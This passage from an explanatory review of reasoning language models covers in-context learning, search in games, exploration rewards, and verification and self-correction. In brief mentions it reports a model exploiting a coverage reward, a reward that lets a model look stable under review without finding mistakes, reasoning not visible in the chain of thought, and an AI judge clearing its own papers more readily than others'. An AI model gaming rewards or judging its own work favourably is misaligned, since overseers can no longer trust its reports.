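The experiments with permutations leave this gap open, because Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand and trained the networks to reproduce them. R1-Zero became far more accurate without such chains to copy. This shows that reinforcement learning can find useful ways to use the extra steps, at least when it starts from a model already trained on a great deal of worked mathematics. It doesn't show that the model found the efficient procedures in the proofs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar result in theory, but only with the right training data. One of its example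 tasks is to find the end of the chain of links that contains a given point. Under the usual conjecture, a single pass of fixed depth can't do this for chains of every length.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't change the number of layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured the longest computation a model can make without passing through something a person could read, such as its chain of thought. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) computed a version of this measure for models with publicly available weights. It closely tracked the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. The large increase in sequential computation has therefore come from longer chains of thought. A different architecture could change that.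 Tang and Lu's design, for example, connects higher layers back to lower ones, so results can return to the bottom of the network without becoming text.

### Byrnes's case for the weights

In a footnote to his March 2026 essay, Byrnes says that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 passes and a chain of thought would not change his argument. His objection concerns what the steps have to work with, so even an unlimited number of them would not resolve it.

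Byrnes's examples of real learning are a program that starts from random weights and teaches itself to play Atari games, AlphaZero after a million games against itself, and a person after 20 years in a new career. Each learner gains new concepts and builds on them through permanent changes to its weights or brain connections. Byrnes doubts that a transformer with fixed weights could imitate millions of such changes using only its activations. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will end up learning is to run it and let its weights change.

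Byrnes illustrates the claim with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers removed every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on it into the context. He expects that the model would not learn the subject, because its weights would contain nothing about matrices and every forward pass would have to interpret the textbooks from scratch.

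Having a subject's textbooks only in context could be a serious handicap in a single pass, because the model has a limited number of layers. To use the idea of an eigenvector (a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line), the model first needs the ideas of a vector, a matrix and multiplication. A model trained on linear algebra can recognize an eigenvector problem within a few layers and use the rest to solve it. A model that has only the textbooks must use some of its layers to assemble the idea from definitions, and must do so again whenever the idea comes up. If the subject builds one concept on another for 300 pages, the model may run out of layers before it starts solving the problem.

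Byrnes compared the model to a man from 30,000 BC who is given 1,000 textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers. Looking up facts about lasers would not help him until he had spent years learning optics. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the point more cautiously, suggesting that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has.

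### The replies

One commenter replied that the model can write itself an explanation, which later passes can use in their early layers instead of starting from the textbooks every time. Suppose the model works through two chapters and writes, "To find the directions a matrix leaves unchanged, solve this equation." Writing that sentence may have taken thousands of passes, but it enters the next pass at layer 1. Later explanations can then refer to earlier ones, as lemmas do in a long proof.

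According to the reply, reinforcement learning can select for this habit. If chains with useful explanations succeed more often, training will make such explanations more likely, including ones no human author would have written. Another commenter expected this pressure to grow as training attempts get longer, because a model can complete a short task using knowledge already in its weights but may have to learn something during a long one.

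The weights don't change between passes, but the context and the KV cache do, which answers the strongest reading of the fresh-eyes argument. The remaining question is how long the notes on each new concept need to be. A definition fits in a sentence, but much of an expert's understanding consists of knowing when an idea applies, which neighbouring ideas it resembles and where it tends to mislead. A beginner who has just read the definition of an eigenvector can check an example, yet may not see that a question about the long-run behaviour of a population calls for one. If a few lines of notes can convey this judgement, a model could build many layers of new concepts in context, but if each concept takes a hundred pages, the notes would soon be too long to use well. Notes that carry over from one run to the next have the same weakness.

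Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's used mathematics and programming problems whose basic concepts were already in the model's weights. It rewarded chains of thought that helped with a particular problem, which is a smaller achievement than teaching oneself a subject.

Another commenter had trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to imitate an algorithm for choosing among gambles with unknown payoffs. The training examples ran for 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. The network ran a real learning procedure on fixed weights, but that procedure needs little more than a running tally for each gamble.

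The commenter glazgogabgolab pointed to an agent trained to imitate another agent's training history, which could reportedly master quite different tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes objected that the agent might simply have copied good strategies from later in that history. After a closer look, glazgogabgolab admitted misreading the main graph, but still thought that another result, on transfer to new tasks, might be valid.

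A commenter called mishka pointed to networks trained by researchers at Sakana, an AI company, that read a document and immediately produce a small set of weight changes for a language model. Byrnes did not count this as the kind of learning he meant. If it worked well enough, it would make his argument matter less in practice without refuting it, because the new material would be in the weights. It would also not be within-context optimization.

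A commenter suggested to Byrnes that, ten years earlier, his reasoning would have ruled out a transformer that could do eight hours of expert programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this work needn't involve learning. The model's training data contained perhaps 2 billion lines of code, as much as a person could read in 100 years without sleep, and someone with that background could do the job by combining familiar ideas. He may well be right, but by this argument success at almost any existing task can count as recombination, so ordinary benchmarks can't decide between Byrnes and his critics.

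### A test with a missing subject

The linear algebra experiment could be much more conclusive, but nobody had run it when Byrnes wrote, and no developer appears to have published a version with a frontier reasoning model since. It would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch. Filtering the training data would also be difficult, because matrices turn up in physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, and a few thousand overlooked pages might be enough to teach the model the basics.

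A useful test would compare the same model under three conditions: answering immediately with the textbooks in context, answering after a long chain of thought with the same context, and answering after training on the textbooks. The problems would have to range from simple applications to ones that combine ideas from several chapters. If Byrnes is right, the long chain of thought would help with the simple problems but fall far behind training on the hard ones. If his critics are right, the gap between the second and third conditions should stay small, though the second would use many more tokens. Reinforcement learning on other withheld subjects, with textbooks supplied, should then narrow the gap further.

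The experiment would also separate two things that the theorems combine, the number of dependent steps a model can take and its ability to use them. More tokens always allow more dependent steps, but they help with a new subject only if the model can turn what it has read into text that makes the next step easier.

### Proofs from late 2026

AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in late 2026. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much advantage quantum computers can have over ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. In December, GeekRadar reported that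 an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat arguments they have read, because specialists had looked for these proofs for years without finding them. The results are also strong evidence that models can make good use of many dependent steps, since a gap anywhere in a long proof can invalidate it.

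The published proofs are weaker evidence about new concepts. People had stated all three problems in existing mathematical language, and the definitions and much of the surrounding theory were available to train on. A new proof can consist of familiar ideas in an unfamiliar arrangement, which is how Byrnes described expert programming. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows, but not that the argument contains a new idea. The proofs also don't show how much of the work depended on what the model learned during the run and how much on earlier training.

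The proofs may hold better evidence. Mathematicians often solve a hard problem by defining a new kind of object and then showing that it behaves well. If a model introduced such a definition early in a run, with no close counterpart in the literature, and then used it correctly in dozens of later arguments, that would count strongly against Byrnes. Readers can check the proofs for such a definition. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in November that human experts had gone through its proof and understood it.

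## How reasoning models explore alternatives

A long chain of thought gives a model enough sequential steps to search, but the model could use them all to follow a single line of reasoning. The words "wait" and "retry" in R1-Zero's output are only weak evidence that a model explores alternatives. Researchers have since reconstructed the options that models consider in their chains of thought and tested which ones affect the final choice.

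### The parts of a search

The television game *Countdown* asks players to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each at most once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 25 and the target is 99. A model's chain of thought might go like this:

1. 25 × 3 = 75, which leaves 24 to make from 6 and 8.
2. 6 + 8 = 14, 8 − 6 = 2 and 6 × 8 = 48. None of them is 24, so go back.
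3. 99 is 3 less than 102, and 102 = 6 × 17.
4. 25 − 8 = 17, so (25 − 8) × 6 − 3 = 99.

These four lines contain all the parts of a search:

- A state is the situation reached so far. After 25 × 3, the state is the numbers 75, 6 and 8.
- The candidate moves are the options in that state, here the ways of combining two of the numbers.
- Evaluation is a judgement of how promising a state is. In line 2, the model judges that 75 leads nowhere.
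- The choice of what to expand is the decision about which state to work on next. The model returns to the original four numbers.
- Stopping is the decision to end the search, which the model makes when it reaches 99.

With four numbers, if a player always subtracts the smaller number from the larger and divides the larger by the smaller, there are 24 possible first moves, then 12 and then 4, which makes 1,152 complete sequences. With six numbers, as on television, there are about 2.8 million. In the chain above, the model tries only a handful. It drops the 75 branch early, without trying 75 × 8 ÷ 6, for example, which gives 100. The branch contains no solution, but the model dropped it without proving that.

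The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches in which a separate program directs a language model and keeps a frontier, a list of partial solutions it can still extend. According to the survey, a broader search can fail if the scores for partial solutions are unreliable. When a reasoning model works alone, its only frontier is the text it has written and can still use.

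### A four-in-a-row tournament

Chen, Li and colleagues studied how models search by having them play a board game (*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, 2026). Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers chose this game because chess and Go are so common in training data that a model might play them from memory.

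In a tournament among 27 models, each pair played four games. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 14 models whose full reasoning is readable, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. All 14 date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best models of December 2026.

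These models produced 9,696 chains of thought. GPT-5 converted each chain into a tree, with the player's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. In a check on 140 chains, GPT-5 found the same maximum depth as a human annotator in 98.6% of cases and exactly the same tree in 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

Models with larger trees won more often. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which Chen and colleagues ran at two levels of reasoning effort. With the same weights, it produced larger trees and won more games at the higher level.

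The trees were shallow, however. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated that they looked 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further. That study inferred depth from people's choices instead of reading it from a written record, so the two ranges are only roughly comparable.

Search breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate (p = 0.0025). Search depth did not significantly improve the prediction after controlling for breadth (p = 0.82). However, the analysis included only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so depth may still have a modest benefit.

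### Do the deep branches affect the choice?

A model can write out a long sequence of moves and replies without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues fitted formulas that predict a model's move from its own tree. Each formula uses a score h for a board position, based on features such as three in a row and closeness to the centre. The value of a position after the model's own move is

V = (1 − γ)h + γ × (the lowest V among the opponent's replies in the tree).

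If the tree contains no replies, V equals h. At γ = 1, the formula uses the whole tree and assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. At γ = 0, it is myopic. It scores each position right after the model's own move and ignores everything deeper.

Suppose move A scores 5 at first but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 3 at first and 2 after the best reply. A myopic player chooses A, and a player who uses the whole tree chooses B. The preferred move switches from A to B when γ rises above 1/3.

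The myopic formula predicted the choices better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so some models may give deeper positions a little weight.

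Even a myopic score reflects an obvious danger on the next turn if it counts the opponent's three in a row. The models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games. The formula leaves out anything that only the written lookahead would reveal.

The researchers also removed paragraphs from the chains of three models and had each model choose again from what was left.

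| Paragraphs removed | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the first move alone put back | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also put back | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |
| Final decision and everything about the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |

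Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the decision, so the chain of thought clearly matters. Putting back the deeper paragraphs made hardly any difference. But a paragraph such as "so this move is safe" may sum up a long lookahead while naming only the first move, and the researchers would have counted that paragraph as shallow. The experiment therefore shows that models didn't need to reread the deep lines, but it is weaker evidence that those lines had no influence when the model first wrote its verdict.

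Looking only a short way ahead may be sensible. A model that loses track of the board after three imagined moves would do badly if it relied on the fourth. Outcome reward also does little to remove lookahead that a model doesn't use.

### Finding the right candidate in Go

In four-in-a-row, the models that considered more first moves did better, perhaps because they were less likely to overlook a threat. The life-and-death problems of Go demand more concentration, because a player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones however the opponent replies. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models 600 such problems in two versions. The models chose among four possible first moves in one version and had to find the move themselves in the other.

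The researchers compared the models with two game-playing programs. One ran a tree search with no learned estimate of which moves are good. The other, KataGo, guides its search with a neural network trained on Go. Each was limited to 200 simulations or positions per problem.

| Accuracy | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
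| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 27.8% | 34.0% | 4.4% |
| Unguided search | 33.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% |
| KataGo | 97.0% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% |

Both language models did worse when they had to propose the moves themselves, but they still beat the unguided search, which fell to 5% on easy problems and 1% on hard ones. Without options, Gemini also beat KataGo on the easy problems, though KataGo was far ahead on the hard ones. The models can evidently identify promising moves, but much less reliably as the problems get harder.

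Stronger models tended to reach the correct move earlier and then keep working on it. When they failed, they had often never proposed the right move, or had checked it only briefly. Bai and colleagues combined these behaviors into a measure of search efficiency, which tracked accuracy better than a measure based on token count. The link with accuracy is partly built in, because the measure rises when a model spends effort on the correct move. The drop in accuracy when models weren't given four moves to choose from is more informative, although guessing among the four would already give 25%.

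### Rewarding a model for exploring

If a model overlooks good options, one remedy is to train it to consider more of them. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied in-context exploration, in which a model generates, checks and refines several hypotheses within one chain of thought. They measured it by state coverage, the number of different states a chain visits, treating the last ten tokens at each point as the state. A chain that keeps repeating the same sentence therefore covers few states, however long it is.

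A chain of L tokens can cover at most about L states, so exploring many states requires a long chain. But a model sampling token by token rarely produces a very long one. If the chance of stopping at each token is at least ε, the probability of reaching length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1). With ε = 0.001, at most 37% of chains would get past 1,000 tokens, 0.7% past 5,000 and 0.005% past 10,000. Training can only reinforce chains that the model produces, so it seldom rewards a long exploration that succeeds, a problem the researchers call the shallow exploration trap.

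A model can escape the trap, because training can also lower ε, as it did for R1-Zero. But in tests on a small model, Wang, Yan and colleagues found that GRPO stopped lengthening the chains after a while. GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole attempts instead of single tokens, lengthened them only slowly. With both methods, the share of distinct states fell as the chains grew, because the model filled some of the extra length with repetition.

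Their remedy adds two terms to the usual reward for a correct answer. The first deducts 0.3/9,000 of a point from a wrong answer for each token it falls short of a target length, so a wrong answer that is 3,000 tokens too short loses 0.1 points. The target is somewhat longer than the original model's response to that problem. This penalty doesn't apply to correct answers, so the model can still be brief when it succeeds. The second term penalizes chains that repeat the same ten-token strings too often. The researchers did not reward state coverage directly because the model learned to exploit that reward.

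Adding the terms to GSPO raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 49.4% to 53.8% on five mathematics benchmarks and from 66.1% to 67.6% on three tests outside mathematics. The gain in mathematics was 2.0 points for a version of the model that had already been trained further and 3.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With GRPO instead of GSPO, the average rose by 3.3 points, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

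The gains show that small models can benefit from a push to keep going after a failure. Some of the additional states may not be new ideas, because a reworded version of an old argument also counts as a new state. Backtracking did increase, from 103 to 121 instances in the researchers' count. The length term favors long chains, though only for wrong answers, whereas Xiang and colleagues proposed discounting long chains.

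### Local steps and the space of possibilities

Exploration also depends on knowing what can be reached. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for distinct abilities behind models' scores on 1,040 planning questions. Some questions ask whether an action is currently allowed or what it would change. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

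The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity was a formula with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two difficulties for each question, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, if θ₁ − b₁ is 3 and θ₂ − b₂ is −2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising θ₁ by another 2 points barely increases that chance, because the second factor stays at 0.12.

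The researchers call θ₁ operational reasoning, which covers single actions and their immediate effects, and θ₂ structural enumeration, which covers the whole space of states that actions could reach. Operational reasoning improved with model size and when models wrote a chain of thought, but structural enumeration stayed roughly flat. The study used open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families with at most 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish that frontier models have the same weakness.

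Some models also got files for recording the frontier, visited states, dead ends and possible answers. A single chain of thought lacks this bookkeeping, but seven of the eight models that could use the files scored no better overall than with an ordinary chain of thought.

In another test, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about whether a fact could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in code. The verified list did not improve accuracy on questions about facts that every plan must pass through, and on the hardest kind of question accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. The lack of such a list therefore explains at most part of the model's weakness.

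Agents face a related problem when an early action limits what they can do later. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To find where a film's composer was born, for instance, an agent must go from the film to the composer and then to the composer's birthplace. A link from the film to its filming location might look better at first because it leads straight to a place, but that place is not the composer's birthplace.

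The researchers built traps of this kind. Agents that chose each link by its immediate score fell into the trap at the first step 55.6% of the time and recovered from 5.4% of their first errors. Keeping several partial paths open didn't prevent the mistake, because the agents still ranked the paths by the same immediate scores. A planning program called FLARE simulated what would follow from each option, revised the option's value accordingly, and committed to only one action at a time. With FLARE, agents fell into the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of their first errors. On one set of questions, average accuracy across eight combinations of model and agent software rose from 59.8% to 71.8% with FLARE.

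The paper's conclusion that reasoning is not planning depends on defining reasoning as choosing the action with the best immediate score. The main experiments used Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. A reasoning model can write out the consequences of two actions before taking either. In a simulated household, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded on 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent using FLARE and 61.3% for one that relied on prompting alone. Training can therefore achieve much of what a separate planning program does, at least on tasks like these.

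### Circling back and giving up too soon

A model that explores can still misjudge when to change course. It may return to ideas it has already examined, or abandon a good one before working it out.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) call repeated returns to the same idea "rumination". In the reasoning chains they studied, R1 typically restated the problem, worked through it once, and then reconsidered its answer several times. Some of these later passes tried a new approach, but many repeated an earlier check. The harder the math problem, the more R1 repeated exact phrases and reused the same words.

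One problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. R1 treated the three as a single block. That leaves six units, which can sit around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can change places within the block in 3! = 6 ways. The product, 720, is correct. R1 then fixed Pierre's seat, put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. That count leaves out the arrangements in which Pierre sits at one end of the group. R1 returned to 240 on its 13th pass and reached 480 on its 20th.

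R1's two methods gave different answers, which was evidence that one of them contained a mistake. R1 needed to find the hidden assumption in the second method, which repeating the calculation couldn't reveal. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar reasoning pattern in Qwen3 but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the pattern may depend on how developers train a model.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes the opposite failure, which it calls underthinking, where the model switches to a new idea before following a promising one far enough. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought in a single solution. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found premature switching more often on harder problems and in wrong answers, including those of small models trained on R1's outputs.

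That pattern doesn't prove that switching causes errors, because a hard problem could both make a model fail and lead it to try more ideas. Leaving a dead end is often right, as in the *Countdown* example, so a blanket penalty on switching could keep a model on lines it should drop. *SteadyThought* (2026) therefore makes the model follow the line it was about to abandon to an answer, and trains it to stay with promising lines while leaving it free to explore elsewhere.

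These studies of rumination and switching used older or smaller models, and the newest systems may do less of both. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) found that on competition mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning branched much less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but reached a similar depth. Astra's initial ideas may be better, or it may reject weak ones within its forward passes, before they appear in the text.

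## How reasoning models check and revise their work

Exploring alternatives helps a model only if it can tell which are right. Some of the models that failed the Go problems had proposed the right move but checked it only briefly. Checking matters even more when a solution takes many steps, because one unnoticed mistake can invalidate every later step that depends on it.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a solver has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing each one correctly. If the solver can test only complete solutions, each attempt succeeds with probability (1/10)²⁰, so it needs 10²⁰ attempts on average. If it can reliably check each step before moving on, it needs about ten tries per step, or about 200 in total.

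An unreliable check removes much of this gain. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time, and 10 out of 100 guesses at a step are right. The check accepts 9 of the 10 right guesses and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance that 20 accepted steps are all right is then (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The table assumes that the solver finds out whether its final answer is right and starts again if it isn't.

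| Verdicts that are right | Accepted steps that are right | Chance that all 20 are right | Steps tried per correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 200 |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 84% | About 240 |
| 99% | 91.7% | 18% | About 1,060 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 in a million | About 117 million |
| 80% | 31% | 1 in 17 billion | About 1.3 trillion |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 4 × 10²¹ |

Accepting wrong steps raises the total far more than rejecting right ones. A check that rejects 10% of right steps but makes no other errors raises the total from 200 to about 222. A check that instead accepts 10% of wrong steps raises it to about 40 million.

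Requiring a step to pass two separate checks, each 90% reliable, reduces the total from 117 million to about 1,800, but only if the checks' errors are independent. When R1 recounted the seating arrangements and got 240 again, the recount added nothing because it relied on the same hidden assumption.

Real problems are usually easier, because several routes may lead to the answer and a model that notices a mistake late can often repair one step instead of starting again. The model may also pick the right step far more often than 1 time in 10. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 steps in 12% of attempts without any checking.

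### Recognizing an answer

A model has a generation-verification gap when it is better at judging answers than at producing them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that this gap is common in reasoning because a model has to discover a whole chain of deductions that fits together to produce a solution, but only has to test whether each deduction follows to check one.

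Xiang and colleagues give an example from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates around one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. Very few succeeded, although the solution takes only a few sentences and no advanced knowledge. It starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reason for that choice becomes clear only at the end. The finished argument takes minutes to follow, but contestants had to find the starting line without knowing whether it would lead to a proof.

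The size of the gap depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. Computational gaps can be very large. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a tour of a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed tour of 50 points means looking up 50 links and making sure that no point repeats, but no known method finds such tours quickly in every large network.

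A model can also learn to check answers without learning to solve problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for a verifier that scores answers by the probabilities a language model gives them. The model can become a reliable verifier without raising its chance of producing a correct answer by more than a constant factor. If that chance starts at one in a trillion, a hundredfold increase leaves it at one in ten billion.

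Models tend to gain little from checking their own answers when checking means doing the work again. A model that misreads a word problem while solving it may well misread it again while checking. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much seven Qwen-1.5 models improved on school mathematics problems when they used their own judgements to select among their answers. Across eight ways of judging, the effect ranged from a gain of 7.4 percentage points to a loss of 5.6. The smallest model never gained more than 0.4 points, while the largest gained between 2.0 and 6.4.

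Factual gaps depend on what the model saw in training. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and after further training on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed while their ability to confirm facts declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one, so asking a model to confirm an answer can't show which version is current.

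Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize answers that had very little coverage in the training data. They could recognize but not recall answers with somewhat more coverage, and could do both when there was plenty. A longer chain of thought is unlikely to help a model with lottery numbers that aren't stored in its weights.

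The gap between how well a model judges work and how well it produces it is hardest to measure in matters of taste. A model may prefer a stronger model's prose to its own without being able to write as well, but there is no answer key to check whether the preference is right.

### Asking a model to look again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers to reasoning tasks by reviewing them without outside feedback, as many researchers hoped at the time. The models struggled to correct themselves, and their accuracy sometimes fell.

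A review can lower accuracy even if the model fixes mistakes more readily than it introduces them. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)f − ph.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and reviewing its work fixes 10% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. The review gains 2 percentage points and loses 4. If the model starts at 50%, the same review gains 5 points and loses 2.5. The more accurate a model already is, the less readily it should change its answers.

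Better models may also have fewer easy mistakes left to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to the stronger model making deeper errors, for instance in its approach to the problem rather than its arithmetic. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

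Successes with outside help don't contradict the 2023 result. A model that repairs a program after seeing an error message didn't have to notice the error on its own, and may not have had to locate it either. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction from unaided self-correction, which it argues should be judged task by task.

### What reinforcement learning changed

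Outcome reward acts directly on f and h, because a chain of thought is rewarded if it turns a wrong answer into a right one but not if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Over many problems, training should therefore favour reviews that correct more answers than they spoil. R1-Zero learned to re-examine its work from outcome reward, without separate training in self-correction.

Other methods train the skill explicitly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns, and S²R trains a model both to verify and to correct, with rewards for the process as well as the final result. Rewarding only the last answer lets a model earn the reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The model would look stable under review without having learned to find mistakes.

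A more direct test is to plant an error in a model's reasoning and let it continue. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with models from the R1 and Qwen3 families. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer while leaving the error uncorrected in the text.

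Qwen3-4B, a small model, corrected itself openly much more often:

| Problems with a planted error | Open correction | Right answer with the error left standing | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.7% | 20.1% | 62.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 81.9% | 10.8% | 92.7% |

These rates are high for models without outside help. The silent corrections also show that models do some checking inside their forward passes, so a chain of thought doesn't record all of it.

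However, planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's own, because a planted step may be one the model was unlikely to write, while its own mistakes are steps to which it gave a high probability. The rates also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which would require running the same test on each model before and after that training. Part of the evidence that training improved self-checking is R1-Zero's large gain in accuracy, but that gain had other causes as well.

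### A second model or a program

A model that checks its own answer relies on the same knowledge and misunderstandings that produced it. A second model may have different weaknesses, which would make its errors more independent of the first model's. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models can still make the same mistake.

Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. One of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, also served as judge and reviewed each of the 135 resulting papers four times. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that human scientists always agreed with Astra about the direction of the research, but agreed about its scientific quality in only around two-thirds of cases. Astra judged 11 of its own 15 papers to be free of integrity violations, more than it cleared for any other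 system. Astra may well have been the best system, but a judge that wasn't competing would have given stronger evidence.

Groups of models have similar limits. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks and criticized each other's studies. They often retracted their own mistaken claims before publication. But when reviewers relied only on a paper's text, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. One group of agents started a journal that ran the code and data, which caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

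Running a program can add information that neither the author nor the reviewer had, because it does the calculation instead of judging whether the description sounds right. A proof checker comes closest to the first row of the 20-step table, since it checks every step against fixed rules and almost never accepts a wrong one. This helps explain the AI Security Institute's finding that extra computation helps most where work can be checked. A test suite is less strict, because a wrong program can still pass every test in it. Even a proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask.

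### Right answers abandoned

Solving a problem also depends on accepting an answer at the right point. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif interrupted three models as they worked on problems from the 2024 AIME and inserted a complete, correct solution into the chain of thought. They introduced it with "Alternatively", so that it read as the model's own new idea, and repeated the test at different points in each chain.

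After a correct solution was inserted into their reasoning, the models often kept going, doubted it or dropped it for a wrong one. On one hard problem, none of the three models reached the right answer with confidence. One accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion and gave its remaining time as a reason. On another problem, a model consistently accepted the solution only after its 17th line of thought, perhaps because it needed some earlier work to understand the argument.

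A careful checker should test an unexplained solution, so doubting one is not always a fault. But these models also failed to confirm the solution after thousands of tokens, which suggests that they couldn't follow the proof or gave too much weight to their own earlier reasoning. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues didn't report an overall rejection rate. Two of the models had learned by imitating R1, the third had only 1.5 billion parameters, and all three are far behind current systems.

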